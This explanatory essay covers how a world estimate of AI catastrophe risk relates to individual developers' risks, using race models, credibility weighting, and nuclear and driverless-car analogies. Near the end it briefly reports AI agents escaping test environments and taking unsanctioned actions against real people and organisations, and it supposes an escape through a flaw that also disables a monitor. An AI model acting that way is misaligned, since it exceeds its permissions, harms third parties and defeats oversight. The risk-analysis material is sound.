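An analyst can convert the world figure exactly with two more numbers. Let *m* be the average number of developers that fail, given that at least one does, and let *q* be the chance that only one fails, given the same. Then

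own risk = *W* × *m* / *n*

marginal risk = *W* × *q* / *n*

If two developers fail on average, and in half the cases only one does, each developer's own risk is 4% and its marginal risk is 1 percentage point. Forecasters could estimate *m* and *q* along with *W*, but the published surveys described earlier did not collect either estimate.

The realistic row depends on the kind of catastrophe. Independence may be a fair approximation for a catastrophe caused by a badly configured network, since that fault is mostly specific to one company. Forecasts of extinction depend heavily on whether anyone can control very advanced AI, and the answer may be much the same for every developer. If so, the lower rows are more plausible, and each developer's own risk could be several times the figure found by dividing the world's risk among developers.

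If the developers are not equally risky, the limits on each one's risk are much looser. One of the five could have a risk of 6% and the others 1% each, or one could account for the whole 10%. A world figure alone sets no lower limit on a named company's risk.

### From five developers to the world

Developers' individual risks don't determine the world's risk either, because the total depends on how often their failures coincide. Suppose an auditor examines five companies separately and gives each a 10% risk. The world's risk could be anything from 10%, if they always fail together, to 50%, if their failures never coincide. If the failures are independent, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

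The world's risk is lower under the original shared method, which has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If it is unsafe, each of the five developers independently has a 50% chance of failing, so the overall probability that at least one fails is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 19.4%.

Each company's own risk is 10% in both cases, but closing one company would lower the world's risk by 6.6 percentage points in the independent case and by only 0.6 points in the shared-method case, because the other four would still be using the method. Making the method safe would remove all 19.4 points of the world's risk in the shared-method case.

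### Overdetermination and blame

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, like the death of the fish in the lake. Under a common test, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without the act. This test leads to the absurd conclusion that neither factory killed the fish.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure an act's responsibility for an outcome by counting the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If that number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six voters in the majority has a responsibility of 1.

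By this measure, if a common cause makes all five developers' systems fail, and any one failure would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, each developer's responsibility is 1/5. If only one developer's system fails, that developer's responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0.

Responsibility also depends on timing. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but his responsibility is 0 and hers is 1/2. Likewise, a developer whose AI was days away from causing a catastrophe would bear no responsibility if another company's AI caused it first, although the two AIs might have been equally dangerous.

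Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility because blame depends on what people knew, or should have known, when they acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives available to them, so they do not settle who acted wrongly.

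These degrees also can't be used to divide up a probability, because they don't have to add up to 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) says that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". The degrees add up to 11/6 for the 11–0 vote and to 6 for the 6–5 vote.

Bank regulators have wanted shares that do add up to the total. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, explain that regulators design some safeguards for the whole financial system but have to apply them to individual banks, so they need a rule for dividing the system's risk among institutions. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (2010) uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which gives shares that add up exactly to the total. Each institution's share is the risk it adds when it joins the system, averaged over every possible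 order in which the institutions could join one at a time.

Five equal developers would each get a Shapley share of 2 points out of 10 in every row of the table above, so dividing the world's figure by five always gives the correct share. But the share is the same whether closing one company would lower the world's risk by 2 points or not at all, so a regulator can't use it to predict how much closing one would lower the risk.

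### The dispute over "Marginal risk is BS"

AI researcher David Krueger confused a share of the total risk with a marginal risk in his blog post *Marginal risk is BS*, and a reader corrected him. Krueger argued against judging a new AI system only by how much danger it adds to what other developers already create, a test that some companies include in their safety policies. He counted between three and ten frontier developers, so he estimated that "naively" one developer's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. He argued that dividing a risk of human extinction by three to ten is unlikely to make it acceptable.

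The reader replied with a counterexample. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making any such AI they build safe. The first developer to build one determines the outcome, because a safe AI would stop the others from building dangerous ones. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With two developers, it is 86.4%.

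| Developers | Chance that somebody builds such an AI | World risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total. Krueger's method would have assigned it a third of the total, or 29.76 points. This equals the average of the three additions in the table, so his estimate is correct as a Shapley share but about ten times too high as a marginal risk.

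Krueger agreed that his analysis was too naive and added a footnote giving two reasons why the estimate is too high. One is overdetermination, which he compares to drawing two aces when one is enough to win. The other is that developers use similar technology, so their risks are not independent. He adds that having more developers also increases competition, which could encourage them to take more risks.

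In his reply, Krueger also noted that the naive estimate is more accurate when the risk is small. This is true if failures are independent, as these figures for five equal developers show:

| World risk | One-fifth of it | Own risk of each | Fall in world risk if one were absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 2% | 2.1% | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 10% | 12.9% | 7.4 points |
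| 90% | 18% | 36.9% | 5.8 points |

If the world risk is 90%, each developer is far more dangerous than if it is 50%, but removing one would reduce the world risk by less, because another will probably fail anyway. A small world risk doesn't make the naive estimate accurate if failures have a common cause. If a 1% risk came entirely from one flaw that made all five developers fail, each developer's marginal risk would still be zero.

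Krueger's main objection is moral, and the reader's arithmetic does not answer it. He imagines a laboratory careless enough to have a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether its work becomes acceptable if a second laboratory is just as careless. The marginal approach would not excuse the first laboratory here either, because if the two risks are independent, the total is 1.99% a month and closing one laboratory would lower it by 0.99 points. The numbers support the excuse only when the same disaster would probably have happened anyway, as in the reader's example. Even then, all three developers could use the excuse at once, and none would have to act on an 89% risk.

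Another reader pointed out that people who build advanced AI usually claim that their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, which would make their marginal risk negative. Suppose one of the three developers, Alder, has a 50% chance of making its AI safe, while the other two still have a 10% chance each. The world's risk is then about 76%, compared with 86.4% without Alder. Alder's presence therefore lowers the world's risk by about 10 points, even though Alder has a 16.5% chance of causing the catastrophe itself. The argument works only if Alder really is safer and its presence does not make the others less careful.

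### When rivals change their conduct

The analysis so far has assumed that the other developers would behave the same way if one were absent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show in *Racing to the Precipice* how much can depend on this assumption. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

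A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. The cost is the extra danger, ε, but the team itself adds that danger only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The benefit and the cost balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so

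*s* = µ/(*en*) and disaster risk = 1 − µ/(*en*)

as long as µ is less than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. Extra teams raise the risk because each team becomes less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI. The advantage gained by cutting corners stays the same.

If *e* is 1 and µ is 4.5, for example, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.9, which gives the world a 10% risk of disaster. Each team has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its own risk is 2%. In the model, if one team disappeared, the other four would raise their safety level to 1 and the world's risk would fall to zero. If they kept their safety level at 0.9 instead, the risk would stay at 10%, because one of them would win with an equally dangerous AI. Adding a sixth team to the original five would raise the world's risk to 25%.

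A marginal risk of 10 percentage points is five times the limit derived earlier, which assumed the others would not change their behavior. The drop to zero is an extreme result of a very simple model. If µ were 1, the departure of one of five teams would lower the risk only from 80% to 75%.

More teams can also make the world safer. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When *e* is 0.5 and µ is 5, the disaster risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When µ is 1, so that capability matters less than cutting corners, the risk rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

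In most later models, competition adds to the danger, but for different reasons. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a larger group of teams is more likely to contain at least one that ignores safety, and that team then wins the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

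Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of rivals' conduct from the effect of having more developers. In the main version of the model, adding a lab would not change the total risk if every lab kept working at the same speed. The risk rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five only because each lab devotes more of its computing power to making AI more capable. If each lab instead brings a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

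Gan also considers a lab that stays in the race but almost stops its capabilities research. The other two labs slow down somewhat, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. By Gan's formula, it would have fallen to about 61% if they had not slowed down, so their response accounts for about 4 of the 18 points. If all three labs followed the same restriction, the risk would be 6%. These percentages are illustrations, since the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed other inputs.

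Rivals can respond to one developer's restraint by slowing down or by speeding up. UChicago Harris (2026), summarising work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to doing so. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab can make the others speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what every lab stands to lose in a catastrophe.

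The size of the danger also affects how firms behave. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that would both lose everything in a disaster. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they focus on is for both firms to race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms hold back. In between, either can be an equilibrium. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give different figures for the world because they expect different behaviour from the companies.

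Similar technology may increase competition between developers as well as making their failures coincide. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms are more likely to race to release AI too early when their technologies are more alike. They also find that firms may delay entering the market to learn from a rival's experience. If so, removing the company that went first might leave the others to discover the same dangers for themselves.

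These models show why a world figure can't simply be divided among developers, though none of them estimates empirically how a real developer would react to a rival's disappearance. Division assumes that the developers' separate risks add up to the total. In the illustration of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the five marginal risks add up to 50 percentage points, although the world's risk is 10%. When one common cause makes every developer fail, the marginal risks add up to zero.

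### Questions to ask before dividing

- Which quantity is needed? The chance that Alder causes a catastrophe and the benefit of closing Alder can be far apart, and a fair share of the total may equal neither.
- Who else could cause the catastrophe? If armies and criminals account for 4 of the 10 points and never overlap with the five developers, only 6 points are left to divide.
- How many developers are there, and are they equally risky? If three equal developers accounted for all of the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, each would have an own risk of between 7.2% and 21.5%. With ten, the lower limit would be 2.15%, but the upper limit would not change.
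- If one developer fails, how many others are likely to fail too? The answer gives *m* and *q* in the formulas above.
- What would happen if this developer were absent? Its staff and customers might move to a more careless rival, or the remaining companies might feel less pressure to hurry.

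## How far should a developer's own record change the group figure?

Suppose an analyst uses a group figure of one catastrophe per 100 developer-years, and Alder, the imagined developer from the earlier examples, has operated for five years without one. Alder's record is a reason to put its risk below the group figure. How far below depends on the length of the record and on how much the developers in the group differ.

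### What a clean record rules out

If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in *t* developer-years is e^(−λt). By convention, statisticians exclude a rate at 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/t

By the rule of three, 30 developer-years without a catastrophe exclude, with about 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 10% a year. A true rate of 5% a year would still produce no catastrophes over that period more than a fifth of the time. The 10% is an upper limit, not an estimate, because the rule doesn't show which of the lower rates is most likely.

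Alder's five years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above 0.6 catastrophes a year, and a rate of 0.6 would mean a 45% chance of at least one each year. Ruling out rates above 1% a year would take 300 such developer-years, or three decades for a group of ten developers. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take the same group three centuries.

Even these limits assume that developers fail independently. If the 30 developer-years came from five developers over six years, and the main danger was a cause that would make all five fail together, the record would contain only six independent trials. The limit would then be 50% a year instead of 10%.

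### Rising capability

The rule of three also assumes a constant rate. If the rate changes, a clean record limits only the total risk over the period, and most of that risk may fall in the latest years. Suppose the same five developers fail independently, but their common rate doubles every year and reaches *r* in the sixth. The expected number of catastrophes over the six years is

5 × (*r* + *r*/2 + *r*/4 + *r*/8 + *r*/16 + *r*/32) ≈ 9.8*r*

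Setting this equal to 3 gives an upper limit of about 0.30 for *r*. So the 30 clean developer-years rule out only current rates above 30 per 100 developer-years, three times the limit for a constant rate. If the doubling continued, the limit for the seventh year would be 61 per 100.

If only the last six of the 30 developer-years involved models capable of causing a catastrophe, the limit would be 50 per 100 developer-years. Safeguards may also have improved, perhaps enough to offset the new capabilities, but an analyst would need other evidence of that, because the clean record is also consistent with safeguards that did not keep up.

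### Catastrophes that end observation

A clean record is harder to interpret when a catastrophe would have left no one to examine it. Anyone who checks will count zero human extinctions, whether the yearly risk was 10% or 0.1%. On one view, humanity's survival so far is therefore no evidence about the size of the risk.

The opposing view treats survival as ordinary evidence. If 1,000 worlds have a yearly extinction risk of 10% and another 1,000 have a risk of 0.1%, about 42 of the dangerous worlds and 970 of the safer ones will still have people after 30 years. Someone who reasons as if they were a random survivor would therefore be 96% confident of living in a safer world, while someone who thinks survival is uninformative would stay at 50%. They disagree about whether people can treat their own existence as something that might not have happened, and more data about AI won't settle that.

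The problem matters much less for smaller catastrophes. An event that killed a million people would leave billions to record it, so the absence of any such event caused by AI is a real observation. Listing only surviving companies still introduces a milder bias.

### The gamma-Poisson update

To combine Alder's record with the group figure, the analyst has to describe how the true rate varies from one developer to another. A convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. It gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to

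λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

If Alder has *k* catastrophes in *t* years, the Poisson formula for random events makes the probability of that record proportional to λ^k × e^(−λt). Bayes' rule tells the analyst to multiply the two expressions, which gives

λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *t* in place of *b*. The analyst simply adds Alder's catastrophes to *a* and its years to *b*. The new mean can also be written as a weighted average:

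(*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *t*) = *Z* × (*k*/*t*) + (1 − *Z*) × (*a*/*b*), where *Z* = *t*/(*t* + *b*)

Here *k*/*t* is Alder's own frequency, *a*/*b* is the group figure, and *Z* is the credibility weight, from 0 to 1, given to Alder's own record. The group figure counts as much as *b* years of Alder's own experience, so *b* years without an event would halve the estimate.

The table applies the formula to two invented groups. Both average one catastrophe per 100 developer-years, but the developers in the Gamma(0.1, 10) group vary more. About two-thirds of them have rates below 1 per 1,000 developer-years, and the most dangerous 3% or so account for half of the average. In the Gamma(0.5, 50) group, only about a quarter of developers have rates that low.

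| | Gamma(0.5, 50) | Gamma(0.1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Group figure | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| Weight of a five-year record | 9% | 33% |
| Alder's figure after five clean years | 0.91% | 0.67% |
| Alder's figure after one catastrophe in five years | 2.73% | 7.33% |
| Alder's figure after thirty clean years | 0.63% | 0.25% |

Five clean years lower Alder's figure by about a tenth in the Gamma(0.5, 50) group and by about a third in the more varied group. A catastrophe in those five years would change the figure much more. It would be three times the clean-record figure in the first group and eleven times in the second, where a catastrophe is a strong sign that Alder is one of the few dangerous companies.

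These calculations treat the group's average as known. If the average is uncertain, a catastrophe at Alder should also raise the figures for other developers, and a hierarchical model can adjust Alder's figure and theirs together.

### What sets the weight

The parameter *b* equals the group's average rate divided by the variance in true rates across developers. More variation means a smaller *b* and a larger weight for each developer's own record. If all developers had the same true rate, the weight would be zero no matter how long the records were, because differences between them would be due only to chance.

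Actuaries use a more general version of the same formula. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the standard form, which Bühlmann and Straub published in 1970:

*Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the amount of exposure, such as years or miles. *K* is the average variance of a customer's results around their own true rate, divided by the variance of true rates across customers. For randomly occurring events, *K* equals *b*.

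An insurer with thousands of customers can estimate *K* from past claims. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because if the average risk were low, zero catastrophes at every developer would be unsurprising whether the developers were identical or very different. The analyst has to choose *b* by judgement, and after one catastrophe that choice could move Alder's figure from 2.7% to 7.3%.

Judgement can matter even when there are many events. Jang modelled 648 crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis in four US metropolitan areas. With a common default assumption about how much cities vary, the model's predictions for a new city ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang assumed less variation.

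Multiplying the top and bottom of *t*/(*t* + *b*) by the group figure gives another useful version of the weight:

*Z* = *E*/(*E* + *a*)

*E* is the number of events the group figure predicts for a record of that length. For Alder's five years, it is 0.05. A record starts to outweigh the group figure when *E* exceeds *a*, which may take a few years for common events and centuries or more for rare ones.

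### Nuclear power: counting the world's reactors

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate the risk of a rare disaster at a particular plant. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three well-known accidents that melted reactor cores, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300.

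Even this simple count requires choices. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima after the same tsunami, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Including partial melts at early plants would raise the figure further. Chernobyl's reactor was of a Soviet design that American plants don't use, and operators everywhere changed their equipment and training after each accident. An engineer at an American plant could reasonably object that their reactor isn't interchangeable with the world's past reactors.

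The plant's own history of core melts can't settle the matter, because at the world rate a plant has a 99.4% chance of running for 40 years without one. If *a* were 0.5, its value in the Gamma(0.5, 50) example, those 40 years would have a credibility weight of about 1%.

### Nuclear power: calculating each plant's risk

In November 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked every plant operator to examine its own plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. These Individual Plant Examinations calculated each plant's figure from the rates of smaller failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators then fail one time in 100, and its remaining cooling then fails one time in 50. This sequence would damage the core once in 100,000 years (20 × 100 × 50). The plant's figure is the sum of the frequencies of all such sequences.

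In *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, Camp, Dingman and colleagues reviewed 75 of these examinations, covering 108 reactors. The estimates for all but a few boiling-water reactors fell within a factor of ten of one another. Pressurised-water reactors, the other main type, had higher estimates on average, but the two types' ranges overlapped considerably.

Camp and colleagues divided the pressurised-water reactors by manufacturer and design, but these narrower reference classes did not remove the spread in estimates. Westinghouse's three-loop plants generally had the highest estimates and Babcock & Wilcox's plants the lowest, yet the gap between the two averages was about as large as the variation within either group. One two-reactor plant had estimates well above the others in its group, and another had estimates well below.

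Some of the spread came from real differences between plants, especially in the systems that supply power and cooling water to the safety equipment. But analysts also made different assumptions about backup systems and human error. For example, several plants with a passive cooling device called an isolation condenser had relatively low estimates for some accidents. Camp and colleagues note that some of these plants' operators had generally ignored a possible pump seal failure that would make the condenser useless. A low figure could therefore mean a safer plant or a less thorough analysis.

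All of the estimates left out some dangers. The NRC's summary report, *Individual plant examination program* (NUREG-1560), covers accidents that start inside the plant, including floods, but not fires. Operators studied earthquakes separately. In a review of 28 of those earthquake studies, the estimates ranged from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 4,400 a year, and about a fifth of the reactors had an earthquake risk at least as high as their risk from internal events. Leaving out earthquakes matters when comparing the estimates with the world count, because an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident.

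The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the NRC required owners to do these calculations without setting minimum standards for them. It also complained that the assessments covered only damage to the reactor core, not the used fuel stored in pools nearby. These omissions support its view that the results were too optimistic, at least when the figures are used to estimate a plant's total risk. They matter less when the aim is to find a plant's weakest safety system, which was the NRC's stated purpose.

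### Testing whether plants belong together

The NRC's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003) describes how to combine industry and plant data for events common enough to count, such as pump failures and unplanned shutdowns. The analyst first tests whether the plants could all have the same rate.

Suppose four plants each run for ten years, and a certain fault shuts them down 2, 3, 2 and 9 times. If they had the same rate, the best estimate would be four shutdowns each. A chi-squared test takes the difference between each plant's actual and expected number, squares it, divides by the expected number and adds up the results:

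(4 + 1 + 4 + 25)/4 = 8.5

With four plants, a total above 7.8 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The analyst should therefore not pool these plants as if they had one rate.

The analyst can instead use the industry's experience as a gamma prior and update it with each plant's own count. A Gamma(2, 5) prior, for example, puts the industry average at 0.4 shutdowns a year. Updating it for the plant with nine shutdowns in ten years gives 11/15, or 0.73 a year, which is between the plant's own 0.9 and the industry's 0.4. When the analyst knows only an industry average, the handbook offers a prior with that average and an *a* of 0.5. For an average of one event per 100 years, this is the Gamma(0.5, 50) used for Alder.

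The test is useless for core melts because almost no plant has had one, and it would be just as useless for catastrophes at AI developers.

Engineers at a nuclear plant can list the pumps that might fail and look up how often such pumps have failed elsewhere. AI developers could try to build their figures from smaller failures in the same way, but they know less about how their systems work. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer has no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because that logic comes from training rather than from an engineer's design. Touzet and colleagues also found that the nuclear industry, like the four other sectors they compared, combines probabilities with firm guarantees against the outcomes it considers unacceptable.

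### Driverless cars: a record long enough to count

Driverless taxis produce far more data than reactors or AI laboratories. Researchers compare the crash rate of Waymo's taxis with that of human drivers, whose rate serves as the group figure. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and divides the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which summarises the results, the largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries were also significantly less frequent.

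Waymo has since published figures for more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. EVwire reports that the company counted 707 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 94%. That works out to about 155 injury crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 862, and about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 48.

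The expected number of deaths is much smaller. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US fatality rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would mean two or three deaths in 220 million miles. The table shows the credibility weight of Waymo's record under two assumptions about how much a company's true rate might differ from the human rate. With *a* = 10, the company's rate would typically differ by about a third, and with *a* = 0.5, it could easily be several times higher or lower.

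| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Weight if *a* = 10 | Weight if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 862 crashes | 99% | 99.9% |
| Serious injury or worse | 48 crashes | 83% | 99% |
| Death | 2 to 3 deaths | about 20% | about 85% |

The choice of *a* hardly matters for injury crashes, and an analyst can ignore the human figure there. It matters a great deal for deaths, where the peer-reviewed record is too short to help. Even with no deaths, 56.7 million miles would exclude only rates above 5.3 per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate. Excluding the human rate itself takes between 214 and 273 million miles without a death, so 220 million would be barely enough.

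The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's roads, because it includes rural roads and motorways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's vehicles travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The right comparison also varies between cities. A December 2025 copy of Waymo's safety page lists 0.39 serious crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

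A single city's record can be too short to show whether a developer has reduced even serious injuries. Waymo's June 2026 update reports no serious injuries in more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where a typical human driver would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance and would have a 30% chance of having none by luck. Reductions in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta were statistically significant, so the record there is informative about ordinary crashes but not yet about the worst ones.

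Jang's calculations give Waymo's record in each of the four metropolitan areas a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, although the crashes number in the hundreds. The group is Waymo's operations elsewhere, not human drivers. Crash rates may differ much less between Waymo's cities than between Waymo and human drivers, so the other cities' records remain useful.

Software changes also limit how much a long record can show. Human driving changes slowly, but Jang points out that each new release can suddenly alter how a driverless car behaves, so the system of mid-2023 did not pose the same risk as the system of mid-2024. Counting only the latest version's miles would lower the weights in the table. A frontier developer that replaces its main model several times a year has the same problem, with far fewer recorded events.

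### Near misses

Since catastrophes are too rare to count, an analyst might count near misses instead. A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not, perhaps because one last safeguard worked. The simplest link between the two is

catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

An analyst can estimate the near-miss rate from a developer's record. The chance that a near miss will escalate is much harder to estimate when none ever has, so the analyst has to rely on an assumption from outside the record.

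Each near miss raises the estimate by suggesting that near misses are frequent, but also lowers it by showing a safeguard working. Suppose an analyst initially expects one near miss every ten years, using the prior Gamma(1, 10). The analyst also believes that one near miss in ten would become a catastrophe, and is as confident of this as if they had seen it happen in one of ten cases. The initial catastrophe rate is 10% of 0.1, or 1% a year.

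After five years without a near miss, the estimated near-miss rate falls to 1/15 a year and the catastrophe rate to 0.67%. After five years with four near misses and no catastrophe, the near-miss rate rises to 5/15 and the chance of escalation falls from 1/10 to 1/14, which gives a catastrophe rate of 2.4%. An analyst who counted only catastrophes would record zero in both cases.

The result reverses if the near-miss rate is already well known. With a prior of Gamma(100, 1,000), the same four near misses would barely change the estimated near-miss rate. They would mainly show that the safeguards had worked four times, and the estimated catastrophe rate would fall to 0.74%. People who cite near misses as proof that the system works are therefore right only if they already had good reason to expect that many.

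Waymo's figures allow a rough test of the assumption that the chance of escalation stays the same. At the human rates, about 5.6% of injury crashes are serious. If that share held for Waymo's 155 injury crashes, between eight and nine would have been serious, but the company had about three. Chance alone would produce three or fewer only about 3% of the time. The human share seems to overstate Waymo's serious crashes, perhaps because the mix of crashes has changed. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains, a type of crash that declines more than the total makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes.

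The link can also weaken when incidents become deadlier without becoming more frequent. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* reports that Americans drove less during the pandemic, but deaths rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles. It attributes the rise to a small number of people who sped, drove while impaired or didn't wear seat belts. Not wearing a seat belt doesn't cause more crashes, but it makes each crash more likely to kill, so a safety officer who counted only crashes would miss that change.

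Near misses also need a consistent definition and a matching measure of exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for autonomous vehicles. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, because the incident database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. The calculation also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California. The raw number of incidents rose very slightly over time and the number per mile fell, though neither trend was statistically significant.

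A developer's near miss is most informative about catastrophes that would happen in the same way. The 2026 intrusions, in which AI agents broke out of test environments, are evidence about the risk that an agent will cause a destructive cyberattack. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, because that depends on different knowledge and safeguards.

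The remaining safeguards must also work when the others fail. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment, and the company relies on a monitor that misses one attack in 100. If the agent escaped by exploiting a flaw that also disables the monitor, the chance of escalation could be close to 100% instead of 1%. The shared flaw would not show up in a count of incidents, but people investigating the escape might find it.

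Suppose investigators agree that a developer has one intrusion every five years. The developer's rate of catastrophe from intrusions is 1% a year if one in 20 would grow into a billion-dollar disaster, but 0.01% a year if only one in 2,000 would. Further intrusions that stay small would gradually count against the higher rate, if the agents involved were as capable as the ones the analyst is worried about.

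## Does a developer's figure apply to each of its deployments?

A customer who reads that Alder, the imagined developer, has a 10% yearly risk of a serious incident may want to know the risk of their own use of its models. Alder's figure is a total over everything the company runs:

expected incidents per year = sum over all uses of (interactions per year × risk per interaction)

An invented breakdown shows how uneven the parts can be.

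| Use | Interactions a year | What the model can do | Risk per interaction | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 1 billion | Answer in text | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 |
| Customers' coding agents | 30 million | Run code on a customer's network | 1 in 1 billion | 0.03 |
| Alder's own research agents | 600,000 | Work for days inside Alder's systems | 1 in 10 million | 0.06 |

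The expected incidents add up to 0.10 a year, an average of about one per 10 billion interactions. This average is ten times too high for the chatbot, ten times too low for the coding agents and a thousand times too low for the research agents. If 30,000 customers used the coding agents equally, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of an incident in a year, so applying Alder's 10% to one customer would overstate that customer's risk by a factor of 100,000.

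A rate for a deployment should therefore state the exposure it covers, including how many people use the model, what it is allowed to do and how long it runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives its test agents open internet access and disables some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An incident rate from such tests would be a poor estimate of the rate for a chatbot that can only produce text.

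Session length can matter as much as permissions. In another AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to seize control of a simulated company network, compared with 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A customer's eight-hour session limit would have stopped at least half of those runs before they succeeded.

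### From one interaction to a billion

If each of *N* independent interactions has a known risk *p* of failure, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When the risk per interaction is 1 in 100 million, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over a million interactions, and a failure is almost certain over a billion.

Copies of one model are not independent in this way. They all have the same weights (the numbers set during training), so a flaw in one copy is in every copy. The next table compares two beliefs with the same average risk of 1 in 100 million per interaction. Under the first, every interaction is known to carry that risk. Under the second, there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that causes a failure once in a million interactions, and a 99% chance that it never fails.

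| Interactions | Chance of a failure, known risk | Chance of a failure, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 100 million | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | 1.0% |

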